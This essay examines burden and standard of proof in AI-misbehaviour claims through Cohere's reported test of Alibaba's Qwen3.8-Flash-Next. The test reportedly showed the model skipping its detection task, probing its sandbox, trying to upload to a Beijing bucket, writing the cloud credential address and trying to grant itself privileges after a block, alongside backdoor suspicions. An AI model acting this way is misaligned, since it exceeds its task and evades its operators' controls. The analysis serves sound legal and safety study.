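# Burden of Proof and the Right to Rebut in Claims of AI Misbehaviour

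## How claims of AI misbehaviour arise and what they assert

A claim of AI misbehaviour is an allegation that an AI system did something it should not have done, such as leaking data, attacking a computer or deceiving its user. The accuser may be a rival company, a researcher, a user, a watchdog or a public authority. Since nobody can fine or sue a model, its developer has to answer the allegation, and an adjudicator (a court, a regulator or an independent investigator) decides whether it holds. On 26 October 2026, Cohere, a Canadian AI company, made such a claim against Alibaba, the Chinese technology group that develops the Qwen models.

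### The allegation against Qwen3.8-Flash-Next

Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* describes a test in which one of Alibaba's newest models, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, tried to send a diagnostic file to a storage container in Beijing. Just before that, the model had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. The model is open-weight, which means anyone can download its weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine its behaviour) and run it on their own hardware. Cornelißen (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, puts the model's downloads from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face at more than three million since 24 August.

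Cohere was testing Alibaba's Qwen3.8 on CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark that gives AI agents (models that can run commands as well as write text) routine security-analyst work. The model's defensive task was to write a rule for detecting when someone uses curl, a common command-line tool, to download malicious code into a temporary folder and then runs it. Cohere says the model wrote no rule and instead listed the contents of the temporary folder, checked which file-transfer tools the machine had and read its DNS settings, which govern how it looks up internet addresses. It then issued a curl command to upload a test string to a storage bucket on Alibaba Cloud in Beijing. Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, adds that the model then checked whether the upload had worked. It had failed because Cohere's sandbox (an isolated test environment)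 had no internet connection. TechCrunch dated the run to Friday 23 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026). That was three days before the public accusation.

Cohere put the frequency at fewer than one call in 100,000 across its tests, and when it ran the same prompt again, the model produced a correct detection rule. Cohere calculated that a service running 10 million agent turns a week could see up to 100 such calls in that time. The arithmetic is right, but it uses the upper limit of the rate and assumes that a turn in a live service resembles a call in Cohere's evaluations. The rate itself may be very imprecise. If the run Cohere published is the only one of its kind it saw, the usual 95% interval for a single event extends from about a fortieth of the observed frequency to five and a half times it.

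To find what had triggered the model's behaviour, Cohere then gave it the beginning of its own trace (the record of inputs, outputs, visible reasoning and tool calls in one run) and the start of a command, and let it write the rest, hundreds of times at each step. In 23% to 36% of the completions, the model wrote 169.254.169.254, the address from which cloud servers fetch their temporary access keys. Cohere interprets this as an attempt to get credentials, although its sandbox contained none. Next, Constantin reports, Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk. The share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share naming a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%, with an Alibaba file proxy the most frequent. In a separate offline test, the model tried to create a disk in memory without administrator rights. When the container blocked this,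 the model used a Linux feature to try to give itself those rights in an isolated part of the system.

Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, reported that within hours developers and researchers on X were calling the experiment limited, flawed and conflicted. Their most specific complaint concerns the completions, which Cohere's released script produces by having the model continue a text from just before the web address, without executing anything. The script therefore measures which address the model writes once a network command is under way, and the 23% figures don't show how often the model starts such a command unprompted. The 64 addresses the model generated also include Amazon and Microsoft hosts and plain placeholders, Cornelißen notes, and nobody has tested Llama, gpt-oss or DeepSeek in the same environment. Cohere replies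 that the model made the original upload attempt without being given the start of a command.

Critics also have their own explanation, which IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* sets out. Developers train agents in thousands of simulated environments and reward them for finishing tasks. If many of Alibaba's environments used the company's own cloud for storage, uploading to it could become a habit that the model occasionally repeats when nobody has asked for an upload. Cohere itself lists two possibilities, leftovers from training or a deliberate mechanism for contacting Alibaba's servers.

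After developers asked for more evidence, Cohere put raw material on Hugging Face. IBTimes UK refers to more than one trace, while Cornelißen describes a single trace that ends before the result of the upload command. One researcher, initially sceptical, examined the material and found strong evidence that Qwen could invent suspicious web addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor, meaning a hidden behaviour that a developer builds in on purpose.

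Cohere has a commercial interest in the accusation. It sells its own models to businesses and governments as a "sovereign AI" provider and competes with free models such as Qwen, as a Reuters report on CNA pointed out. The post containing the accusation also included a request that governments clarify whether their restrictions on Chinese AI cover models running on government computers, though one of Cohere's co-founders told TechCrunch that he was not asking for full regulation of open-weight models. This commercial interest doesn't make a trace false. It matters most where outsiders have only Cohere's word: the number of calls behind the rate, the absence of steering in the original run, and the choice of what to publish.

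The coverage includes no statement from Alibaba. Reuters could not reach the company outside business hours on the day of the post, VentureBeat and The Register got no answer to their inquiries, and Cornelißen knew of no statement when writing on 27 October. Alibaba does not appear to have replied in the last days of the month.

### Event, cause and fault

People who argue about this case are often arguing about different propositions. One is that on 23 October this model issued a command to upload a string to a bucket in Beijing. Another concerns the cause, which could be a habit from training, a hidden mechanism or something in Cohere's set-up. A third is that Alibaba was at fault, either because it did something it should not have done or because it neglected something it owed to the people who use its models. Good evidence that the command was issued can leave cause and fault open, and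 that is roughly where the Qwen case stands.

The event has the best support. Cohere was watching the sandbox, recorded the blocked call and has released a trace, and most of the critics' objections concern the later experiments. Some doubt remains because the only witness is a competitor and the published trace stops early. The sceptical researcher's review shows that the model can produce such addresses, which makes Cohere's account slightly more believable but doesn't confirm what happened that Friday. Still, none of the reported objections gives a reason to think that Cohere invented the run.

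If the cause were a working call-home mechanism, one would expect a live destination, a payload worth stealing and a condition that reliably triggers it. Cohere reported that the payload was a test string, and it could not reproduce the behaviour by repeating the prompt. VentureBeat looked up the bucket and found nothing there, though it may have existed on the day of the test. The mixture of Alibaba, Amazon and Microsoft hosts with placeholders looks more like imperfectly reproduced training material than like an instruction to send data to Beijing. So does a detail that Cornelißen takes from The Register, that the model made up an earlier conversation in the same reasoning where it said it would use no tools. This evidence favours the leftover explanation but doesn't exclude a deliberate mechanism, because someone who wanted to hide one would have reason to make it rare and untidy. The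 lack of a comparison with other models matters most here. If an American model in the same sandbox wrote Amazon addresses about as often as Qwen wrote Alibaba ones, little about the behaviour would be peculiar to Qwen.

Knowing the cause would not by itself establish fault. A deliberate call-home mechanism would put Alibaba in the wrong under almost any rule. If the cause was a habit left over from training, fault would depend on what a developer owes to people who download its model for free. That might include a duty to scrub its training environments, to test how the model behaves with a command line and a network connection, or to warn users about what it found. Whoever gives an agent an open connection may also share responsibility. Fault could also be established without knowing the cause, since the law sometimes holds a producer responsible for a dangerous product whatever the origin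 of the defect.

Cornelißen argues that who is right about intent hardly matters to anyone operating the model, because an agent with a command line should never be able to reach an unapproved upload target. That is sound advice about firewalls, but it doesn't apply to the question of whether to penalise Alibaba, which depends mostly on intent and care.

Claims also become stronger as people repeat them. Cohere's technical account concerns one model and one string of placeholder text. Nick Frosst, a Cohere co-founder, said that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting", which extends the finding to a whole family of models. The IBTimes UK headline used the word "secretly", which implies an intention to conceal, although Cohere had said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. Each version needs more evidence than the one before it, but all three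 rest on the same evidence.

Accusers sometimes assert all three things at once. In July 2025 an entity calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub about Pangu Pro MoE, a model from the Chinese company Huawei. *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Korea JoongAng Daily, describes the dispute. HonestAGI reported an "extraordinary correlation" between the Huawei model and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. It inferred a cause, that Huawei had built its model from Alibaba's rather than training it from scratch, and then alleged fault, including possible copyright violations, fabrication in technical reports and false claims about how much Huawei had invested. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab answered within a day. As reported, its statement did not address the correlation but denied that the model was based on further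 training of another manufacturer's model. The lab also said that it had followed the licence terms of any open-source code it used, but didn't say which models it had drawn on. Reuters could not find out who was behind HonestAGI, so readers could not weigh the accuser's interest as they can weigh Cohere's.

### Who holds the evidence

Cohere wrote that nobody outside the lab that trained the model can tell which explanation is right, The Vanguard USA reports. That is close to true, because a developer that releases weights gives outsiders only the finished model. They can run it as often as they can afford, log every step and feed it half-written commands, and Alibaba cannot stop them or alter their copies. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about new models, had compressed versions of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next running on a small Nvidia machine two days after the release.

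Nathan Lambert, whom Willison (2025) quotes on an earlier Qwen release, argued that without the training data, nobody can conclusively rule out that a model would insert backdoors into the code it writes, even with access to its weights. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* lists the training data and methods as undisclosed for the current generation's Qwen3.8-Max too, a sibling of the model that Cohere tested. Alibaba's own records would therefore do more to establish the cause than another thousand completions. Alibaba could check whether its training environments stored files in Beijing buckets. As the operator of the cloud service, it is probably also the only party that can say whether this bucket existed on 23 October and who had registered it.

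Having the records may not be enough to explain a model's behaviour. Ivan Zhang, another Cohere co-founder, told TechCrunch that it is "really hard to assign intention or motivation", and that Cohere had found its own models getting creative about breaking out of their sandboxes. If Cohere has trouble explaining models whose entire training it controlled, Alibaba may not know why this model acted as it did.

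Cohere, the accuser, also holds evidence that Alibaba cannot get on its own. A developer receives no logs from a model running on somebody else's hardware, so Alibaba has no record of Cohere's run. Cohere has the full sandbox logs, the settings, the number of calls behind the one-in-100,000 figure and the results of any tests that found nothing. Alibaba would also need to know exactly which copy Cohere ran, because many compressed and adapted versions of the model are in circulation and a third party's change could affect its behaviour.

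The developer is in a much stronger position when the model is closed, meaning customers can reach it only through the developer's servers. The accuser has a record of its prompts and the model's responses. The developer has the weights, the training data and usually its own logs of that exchange and all other users' exchanges, which it could use to count how often the behaviour occurs. It can also update the model between the accusation and the check, so someone who fails to reproduce the behaviour may have tested a different system. Cohere made a related complaint in its post that buyers of closed services have to take the vendor's word on safety without seeing where the training data came from. Open weights therefore help an accuser considerably in showing what a model does, but they are little help in explaining why.

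### Where claims are judged

What an accuser has to show depends on what happens to the developer if the claim succeeds, which varies a lot by setting.

A court can bind the parties. It can award damages or forbid a company to go on distributing a model, and it can usually order either side to produce documents, which matters a great deal when the decisive records sit inside one company. (Whether a Canadian or American court could in practice get training records out of China is another matter.)

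A regulator has whatever powers its statute gives it, typically to demand information, to fine, and to order changes to a product or its withdrawal. Governments can also stop buying a product. In the week before Cohere's post, The Indian Express reports, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove the products of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, from their systems and barred them from acquiring those products or third-party services developed with them. Such an order need not rest on proof that a particular model was involved in a particular incident. Cohere wanted governments to spell out how far restrictions of this kind reach, so an allegation that no authority has tested can still contribute to legally binding decisions.

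Independent investigators publish findings but cannot impose anything themselves. Their influence comes through the courts, officials and customers who read those findings. How much they find depends heavily on what the parties let them see, as it did when the research organisation METR examined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

Public debate has no adjudicator, closing date or appeal. The penalties are lost customers, damaged reputations and pressure on officials to act, and they can take effect before the accused company's working day begins. The Qwen dispute appears to have remained a public debate through the end of October. Even so, something like a procedure emerged, in which developers on X asked for evidence, Cohere published some, and at least one doubter examined it and reported back.

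Courts and regulators meet the same needs with formal rules. The burden of proof determines who must produce evidence and who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof sets how strongly the evidence must support a claim for the adjudicator to treat it as established. Rebuttal is the developer's chance to answer, but it is of little use if the developer has not seen the material against it. In Alibaba's case, that material would include the part of the trace after the upload command, which Cohere has but the public does not.

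## Who must prove the claim, and how strongly

The burden of proof has two parts. A party meets the burden of production by putting forward enough evidence for the adjudicator to consider the issue at all. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the adjudicator is not persuaded. The law-and-economics scholar Louis Kaplow credits the classic statement of this distinction to an 1890 article by James Thayer. Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2012) adds the question of how strong the winning evidence must be.

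### One allegation, two burdens

Suppose a company that runs Qwen3.8-Flash-Next sues Alibaba. It alleges that the model uploaded one of the company's files to Beijing, that a mechanism Alibaba had hidden in the model caused the upload, and that Alibaba is liable. If the company submits only press articles about Cohere's test, the judge can dismiss the case before Alibaba produces any evidence, because the company has not met its burden of production. A trace containing the upload command would meet that burden for the upload itself. To show the cause, the company might rely on completions like those in Cohere's test, in which the model wrote Alibaba addresses. That is thin evidence of a hidden mechanism, and some judges would dismiss the claim at that point, but suppose this one lets it proceed.

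Alibaba could now produce nothing and argue that the company's evidence is too weak, but this is risky because the judge would then have only the company's account. Suppose Alibaba instead hands over records of training environments in which the model saved thousands of harmless files to similar storage buckets. These records support the explanation that critics gave for Cohere's result, a habit left over from training, and the company now needs to answer them. The practical pressure to produce evidence has moved from the company to Alibaba and back. The burden of persuasion has stayed with the company, so the company loses if the judge cannot choose between a habit and a hidden mechanism. Alibaba would lose on the same record if the law had put that burden on Alibaba.

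Taken literally, the burden of persuasion in a civil case matters only when the evidence is exactly balanced. Kaplow points out that an exact tie formally has zero probability. He infers from the fierce disputes over who should win ties that lawyers expect the party with the burden to show noticeably more than a 50% likelihood. The burden also matters in disputes about AI because a judge who has seen no training records may have no sound basis for assigning any probability to a hidden mechanism, yet must still rule against one side.

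### The default rules

In an ordinary American civil suit, the plaintiff must prove its claim by a preponderance of the evidence, which English and Canadian lawyers call the balance of probabilities. This usually means that the claim must be more likely true than false. Allen and Stein note in *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof* that each party must normally prove its own allegations, so a defendant that raises an affirmative defence (a new fact that would excuse it even if the plaintiff is right) must prove that fact. If Alibaba claimed that the customer had accepted the risk in a licence, it would probably have to prove that.

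American courts often apply a higher standard, "clear and convincing evidence", to allegations of crime or fraud in a civil case. *Legal Probabilism* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests a probability of 0.75 to 0.8 as one interpretation of that phrase. An accuser who says a developer lied about its model may therefore need better evidence than one who says the developer was careless. HonestAGI's paper on Huawei's Pangu model alleged both copying and fabrication, and a court might not have applied the same standard to every allegation.

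A criminal prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Scholars who express this standard as a probability tend to choose about 0.95, while courts mostly refuse to give a number. The Supreme Court of Canada has held that the standard falls short of absolute certainty, and an American appeals court thought that defining it would only "muddy the water". The difference between the criminal and civil standards can decide a case. In 1995 a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder, and the victim's family later won a civil suit against him over the same killing. Kaplow notes that civil-law countries, which include most of continental Europe, don't apply clearly distinct standards to criminal and other cases, and that scholars disagree about how those countries' standards compare with American ones.

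A European Commission fine is formally an administrative penalty, not a criminal one. In competition cases, Article 2 of Regulation 1/2003 requires the authority alleging an infringement to prove it, and a company claiming an exemption to prove that it qualifies. The EU courts require precise and consistent evidence and give the company the benefit of the doubt, which appears stricter than the balance of probabilities. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models for infringing the Act intentionally or negligently, so the Commission would have to prove fault as well as what happened. The courts seem likely to apply the rules of proof from competition cases to such a fine.

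Public debate has no default rule about who has to prove what. Each reader decides, and many decide according to whom they already trust. When developers on X asked Cohere for its traces, they imposed something like a burden of production, and Cohere partly met it. Nobody could impose a burden of persuasion in the same way. Two readers can agree about every line of the trace and still reach opposite conclusions if one thinks Alibaba must clear its name and the other thinks Cohere must prove its case.

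### Why the accuser usually has the burden

An anonymous group can post a paper about a company's model in an afternoon. If the company then had to disprove the paper or accept the penalty, anyone could seriously harm a competitor with little effort. The company may also be unable to disprove the claim. Cohere needed one trace to show that Qwen3.8 had attempted an upload, but Alibaba could not show that no prompt triggers one, even by running the model a billion times.

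Allen and Stein also trace a moral argument to a reading of Immanuel Kant, that a person has a right to count as blameless until they have wronged someone. This is more persuasive for people than for corporations, but a wrongful finding against a company also harms its employees and shareholders. When the accuser is a government, demanding strong evidence also makes it harder for officials to go after a regime's opponents. People usually give this as a reason for the criminal standard, but Kaplow reports the view that it can apply with similar force to civil cases in which the government is the enforcer. A government that wants to favour its own country's AI companies has a similar motive to go after their foreign competitors.

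Access to records is the first argument for putting the burden on the developer instead. If only the developer can look up the cause, true claims about cause will regularly fail when the accuser has to prove them. Putting the burden on the developer would take less work and would probably produce a more accurate answer. It would also give developers a reason to keep good training records, because a developer with no records would lose.

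If the burden of proof fell on whoever holds the evidence, Cohere would still have to prove what happened in its test, because it has the records. Only the burden of proving the cause would move to Alibaba. Even that could give the wrong result, because a developer that honestly doesn't know why its model produced a command would lose. The rule would be hardest on small developers that release models for free.

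A sensible compromise is to leave the burden of persuasion with the accuser and move only the burden of production to the developer. Once the accuser has shown that the event happened, the developer must produce any records it has on the cause, but the accuser still loses if the cause remains unproven. Legislators can go further by writing presumptions into statute. This compromise has some support in the philosophy of evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal scholar Dale Nance argues that a decision should rest on all the evidence one would expect from a conscientious investigation. A file on Qwen3.8 without any of Alibaba's records falls well short of that standard, however suggestive the completions are.

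### How sure the adjudicator needs to be

An adjudicator can make two mistakes. It can act on a false claim or fail to act on a true one, and the right standard of proof depends on how bad each mistake is. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, F the cost of a false finding and M the cost of a missed one. If the adjudicator acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × F. The expected cost of doing nothing is p × M. Acting is the better choice when

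p × M > (1 − p) × F,

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M).

Suppose a false public warning that a model may upload files without permission does 1 unit of harm, because the developer loses some sales until somebody corrects the record. Failing to give a true warning does 9 units, because users go on leaking data. The threshold for issuing the warning is then 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. For a heavy fine, suppose that punishing an innocent developer does 9 units of harm and letting a guilty one off does 1. The threshold rises to 0.9. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

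Suppose the evidence makes the claim 30% likely. Issuing the warning has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 for keeping quiet, so the adjudicator should warn. Imposing the fine has an expected loss of 0.7 × 9 = 6.3, compared with 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 for not imposing it, so the adjudicator should not fine. A regulator can therefore consistently warn the public about a model and decline to punish its developer on the same evidence.

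A low threshold produces many false alarms. If every claim had exactly a 0.1 probability of being true, nine warnings in ten would be wrong. That is tolerable only if readers understand "may upload files" as a precaution. If customers treat the warning as a verdict and cancel their contracts, the harm from a false warning is greater than 1 and the threshold was too low.

John Kaplan, an American law professor, applied this kind of reasoning to trials in "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process" (1968). According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13: Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"*, he argued that verdicts should reflect an expected-utility calculation, and that assuming they do would explain several features of the criminal justice system. The lecture notes also include the objection that a judge or juror should look for the truth, not maximise utility. An adjudicator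 can do both by estimating p from the evidence alone and considering the consequences only when deciding what to do about p.

A threshold of 0.5, the usual reading of the civil standard, assumes that a false finding is as bad as a missed case, as Kaplan noted. If a false finding is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests might suit a criminal case. The threshold depends only on this ratio, so a more serious accusation needs stronger proof, as people often say, only if its seriousness makes a false finding worse by a larger factor than it does a missed case. Kaplow points out that high stakes make wrongful acquittals worse too, and multiplying both harms by the same number leaves the threshold unchanged. If Qwen3.8 really were sending government files to Beijing, for example, missing it would be very harmful.

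The ratio of missed findings to false ones depends on the strength of the cases that reach the adjudicator, so a threshold of 0.9 doesn't guarantee nine missed findings for every false one. The simple formula also includes only two options, acting or closing the case, but real adjudicators can often wait. If Alibaba's cloud records would settle whether the bucket existed on 23 October, asking for them first is probably better than either option, unless the delay itself does harm.

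### Kaplow's objection

Kaplan's method is a way to decide how to respond to the developer's conduct, taking that conduct as given. Kaplow thinks this is the wrong question for most of the law, because the standard of proof also affects what people do before anyone accuses them. Someone considering a harmful act compares the benefit with the expected sanction, which depends on the chance of an accusation, the chance that it succeeds and the size of the penalty. A lower standard of proof makes accusations more likely to succeed, so it deters more harmful acts. But it also discourages some harmless and useful acts, because innocent parties are more likely to lose. Kaplow calls this effect chilling. The best standard balances deterrence against chilling.

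In an invented example, a developer can save €8 million by not cleaning up its training environments. Every developer has a 20% chance of facing an accusation, and the fine is €100 million. Under a strict standard of proof, accusations succeed against 30% of careless developers and 5% of careful ones, so the expected fine is €6 million for a careless developer and €1 million for a careful one. Cleaning up lowers the expected fine by €5 million, which is less than the €8 million it costs, so the developer doesn't do it. Under a looser standard, the success rates are 60% and 15%, and the expected fines are €12 million and €3 million. Cleaning up now lowers the expected fine by €9 million, so the developer pays for it.

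A second developer has a harmless model and would gain €2 million by giving it away. Its expected fine is €1 million under the strict standard, so it releases the model, but €3 million under the looser one, so it doesn't. Whether the looser standard is an improvement depends on how much harm the first developer's model would have done and how many developers are in the second developer's position. It depends very little on whether a particular accused developer is more than 50% likely to be guilty.

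Kaplow therefore concludes that a low standard of proof is best when the harmful acts do extreme damage and can be deterred, and there is little useful activity to chill. The standard should be very high when the harm is small and hard to deter and a lot of useful activity is at risk. He adds that a stricter standard can even increase the number of wrongful findings, because weaker deterrence leads to more harmful acts, more investigations and more chances to blame the wrong party.

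He makes an important exception for decisions about future conduct, such as whether to license a driver or approve a drug. Here the adjudicator is mostly deciding what will happen next, so weighing the harms and benefits of each outcome by their probability is roughly right. Kaplow's example is that an examiner should need more convincing before letting someone drive hazardous cargo than before issuing an ordinary licence. A public warning about a model, or an order to take it off government computers, belongs mostly in this category, so his objection leaves the 0.1 threshold more or less intact. A fine for something a developer did last year is different, and there the 0.9 is much less secure. (Withdrawing a model as a punishment would be a mixture of the two.)

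Allen and Stein replied with three arguments. One is that nobody could collect the information Kaplow's standards need. Their example is trespass. Strolling across a field, parking there with a lover, dumping clean soil and dumping toxic waste have different harms and benefits, so each would need its own standard. People would then adjust their behaviour to the standards, making that information out of date. This problem looks at least as serious for AI, where whole categories of conduct are a year or two old. Kaplow concedes that sensible recommendations would need evidence that isn't readily available.

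Allen and Stein also argue that Kaplow's thresholds behave like likelihood ratios, which compare how probable the evidence is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. Such a ratio leaves out how common the wrongdoing was to begin with, and they think it is a mistake to decide cases on that basis. If very few developers build in backdoors, a suspicious trace should convince us less. This is a fair account of what to believe about Alibaba but a weaker reply to Kaplow, who holds that for past conduct the aim is to set incentives well, and that the prior probabilities don't directly determine the best threshold for doing so.

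Their remaining argument is that the substantive law already does much of what Kaplow wants. Negligence, for example, depends on whether someone took reasonable precautions given what they knew at the time, so the law weighs harms against benefits before the standard of proof applies. *The New Doctrinalism* makes a more basic objection to Kaplow's theory: rules of evidence should be concerned with whether the individual allegation that makes a defendant answerable to a plaintiff is trustworthy. On that view, it would be wrong to find against Alibaba on weak evidence in order to make other developers more careful.

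Lack of information seems to rule out calculating a separate standard for every kind of AI misbehaviour. But the simple formula also needs costs that nobody has measured, and Kaplow is still right that a standard's likely effect on behaviour helps show whether to raise or lower it. There is reason to lower the standard for fines if doing so would mainly make developers check their training environments, and reason to keep it high if they would mainly stop releasing open weights.

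### Event, cause and fault together

An adjudicator might find it 70% likely that the upload attempt happened, 70% likely that a hidden mechanism caused it and 70% likely that Alibaba was at fault. Each proposition meets the "more likely than not" standard. If they are independent, the probability that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so the odds are nearly two to one that at least one is false. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen raised this difficulty in 1977. It is a problem for treating standards of proof as probabilities, because common-law courts seem to accept that a plaintiff who has proved each element has proved the case.

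The propositions in an AI case aren't independent, because a hidden mechanism can't have caused an upload attempt that never took place. If the 70% for the cause is the probability that the attempt happened and a hidden mechanism caused it, multiplying by the 70% for the event would count the same doubt twice. If it is the probability of a hidden mechanism assuming the attempt happened, and the 70% for fault assumes both the attempt and the mechanism, then the joint probability is exactly 0.343, even without independence. If the connection between the three is unknown, the joint probability could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7.

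Philip Dawid, a statistician, proposed measuring support by likelihood ratios instead of final probabilities. Suppose the three propositions are independent and each starts at a probability of 0.5. Evidence that raises each of them to 0.7 multiplies each one's odds by about 2.3. It also raises the probability of the whole accusation from 0.125 to 0.343, which multiplies its odds by about 3.7, so by this measure the whole has more support than any of its parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rafal Urbaniak has shown that this doesn't always hold. Even where it does, a regulator still needs to decide whether the accusation is true, and in this example it is probably false despite the large increase in support.

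In *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, Cheng (2013) treats the civil standard as a comparison between the accuser's account and each specific alternative. If an accusation requires three independent propositions to be true, each with a probability of 0.7, its probability is 0.343. The three alternatives in which exactly one proposition is false have a probability of 0.147 each, the three in which two are false have 0.063 each, and the one in which all are false has 0.027. The accuser wins because the accusation is more probable than any single alternative. Urbaniak objects that the accusation is less probable than the alternatives taken together, which have a probability of 0.657.

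Allen and Stein add that those alternatives remain possible even when ignored, so findings for the accuser would be wrong in about 66 of 100 cases like this one. They also think the method gives strange results when it compares the parties one element at a time. An accuser with a probability of 0.9 on one element and 0.4 on another loses, although its whole account (0.36) is six times as likely as one in which both elements are false (0.06).

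Cheng's method requires the defendant to commit to a single story. That might be reasonable for a driver who was at the scene of an accident, but Alibaba was not there for Cohere's run. It could honestly believe that the cause was either a leftover habit or something in Cohere's set-up without being able to say which. Making it choose would penalise it for lacking evidence that Cohere has.

Allen and Stein propose relative plausibility, in which the adjudicator compares the parties' complete stories for coherence, causal detail and coverage of the evidence, without calculating probabilities. They describe a car accident in which a passer-by, a doctor and the plaintiff all give credible evidence, with probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. Multiplying these gives 0.45, so the plaintiff loses, which they consider a bad mistake because the defendant offers only a self-interested denial. Relative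 plausibility is probably close to how judges and juries think, and it handles the accident well. However, it relies on ordinary experience of witnesses and roads, and very few people have comparable experience of why a language model writes an unexpected web address. The more plausible of two stories can also be quite unlikely, which makes it a poor basis for a heavy fine.

In *Death of paradox*, Clermont turns to fuzzy logic, which treats truth as a matter of degree. Its usual rule makes a combined claim as strong as its weakest part, so three propositions at 0.7 give 0.7 and the difficulty disappears. This approach has some merit for fault, since a developer's testing can be more or less adequate. It doesn't suit the upload command, because Qwen3.8 either issued it on 23 October or did not. If the three figures are real, independent probabilities, about two in three such accusations contain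 an error, whichever rule the adjudicator uses to combine them.

The remaining option is to estimate the probability of the whole accusation directly from all the evidence, accounting for how its parts depend on each other. Opponents of the probabilistic approach have defended this too. Lawyers may find it hard to give up the idea that proving each part separately is enough, but this option seems clearly the best of the five for deciding whether to punish a developer. If each of the three steps in the accusation has a 70% probability given the steps before it, the whole accusation has a probability of 0.343, below both the civil standard and the illustrative 0.9 for a heavy fine. For the whole to reach 0.9, each step would need a probability of about 0.965. A warning that the model may attempt uploads depends only on whether the event happened, and the 0.7 probability of that is far above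 the 0.1 threshold.

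## When the law moves the burden to the developer

If legislators think an accuser's task is too hard, they can write a rebuttable presumption into the law. Once the accuser proves certain facts, the court accepts a further fact without direct proof, though the other side can still win by disproving it. Many legal systems deal with missing people this way. For example, if a wife shows that nobody likely to hear from her husband has done so for seven years, the court presumes that he is dead unless someone proves he is alive.

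Lawyers disagree about how much it takes to rebut a presumption. James Thayer, who separated the two burdens of proof, thought a presumption disappears once the opponent produces evidence against it, so it moves only the burden of production. Edmund Morgan, a later American scholar, thought it should move the burden of persuasion as well. Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence adopts Thayer's view for most civil cases in American federal courts.

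The choice between Thayer's rule and Morgan's can decide a case. Suppose courts must by law presume a hidden mechanism whenever a model contacts its developer's servers unprompted. Cohere's trace would trigger the presumption, and Alibaba might respond with records of training environments that saved harmless files in Beijing. If the judge then can't tell whether the behaviour came from a habit learned in training or a hidden mechanism, the accuser loses under Thayer's rule, but Alibaba loses under Morgan's.

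### The Product Liability Directive

The European presumptions that matter most to AI developers are in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products whether or not they were careless, and it treats software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Article 10 begins with the ordinary rule that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The rest of the article makes this easier because manufacturers, in the Directive's words as quoted by the National Law Review, "have expert knowledge and are better informed than the injured person".

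The process starts with Article 9, which lets a claimant who has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to consider trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which would matter a great deal for an AI system's logs. Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act* lists design records, testing materials and product monitoring data among the evidence a German court might order a defendant to disclose. The defendant may also have to compile information it already has into a new document.

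Article 10 then sets out when the court must presume a defect or a causal link. The rebuttal examples in the table are illustrations.

| What triggers the presumption | What the court presumes | What might rebut it |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | A defect | Independent tests showing that the product was safe |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect | Records showing that the product did comply |
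| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect | Logs showing that the user had altered the product |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link | Footage showing a different cause |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Test results and logs that favour another explanation |

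Several of these triggers are unclear. The duty to disclose covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a manufacturer that never kept logs has arguably not failed to disclose them, though the claimant could still argue that the missing logs made proof excessively difficult. The presumption of a causal link applies once a defect is "established", and the Directive doesn't specify whether a presumed defect counts. It probably does, since otherwise a defendant that withheld evidence of a defect would often benefit from the resulting uncertainty about the cause. Article 10 also gives the defendant a right to rebut every presumption but doesn't set how strong the rebuttal must be, so the disagreement between Thayer and Morgan could reappear in each national court.

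Even if the claimant proves everything, the manufacturer can escape liability by proving one of the defences in Article 11, such as that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. That defence isn't available for software, including updates, within the manufacturer's control. Under the Directive, a manufacturer has control if it can supply updates. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) takes this to mean that a product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply them. It is unclear how this applies to open weights, because a developer can publish a corrected model but can't install it on anybody's machine.

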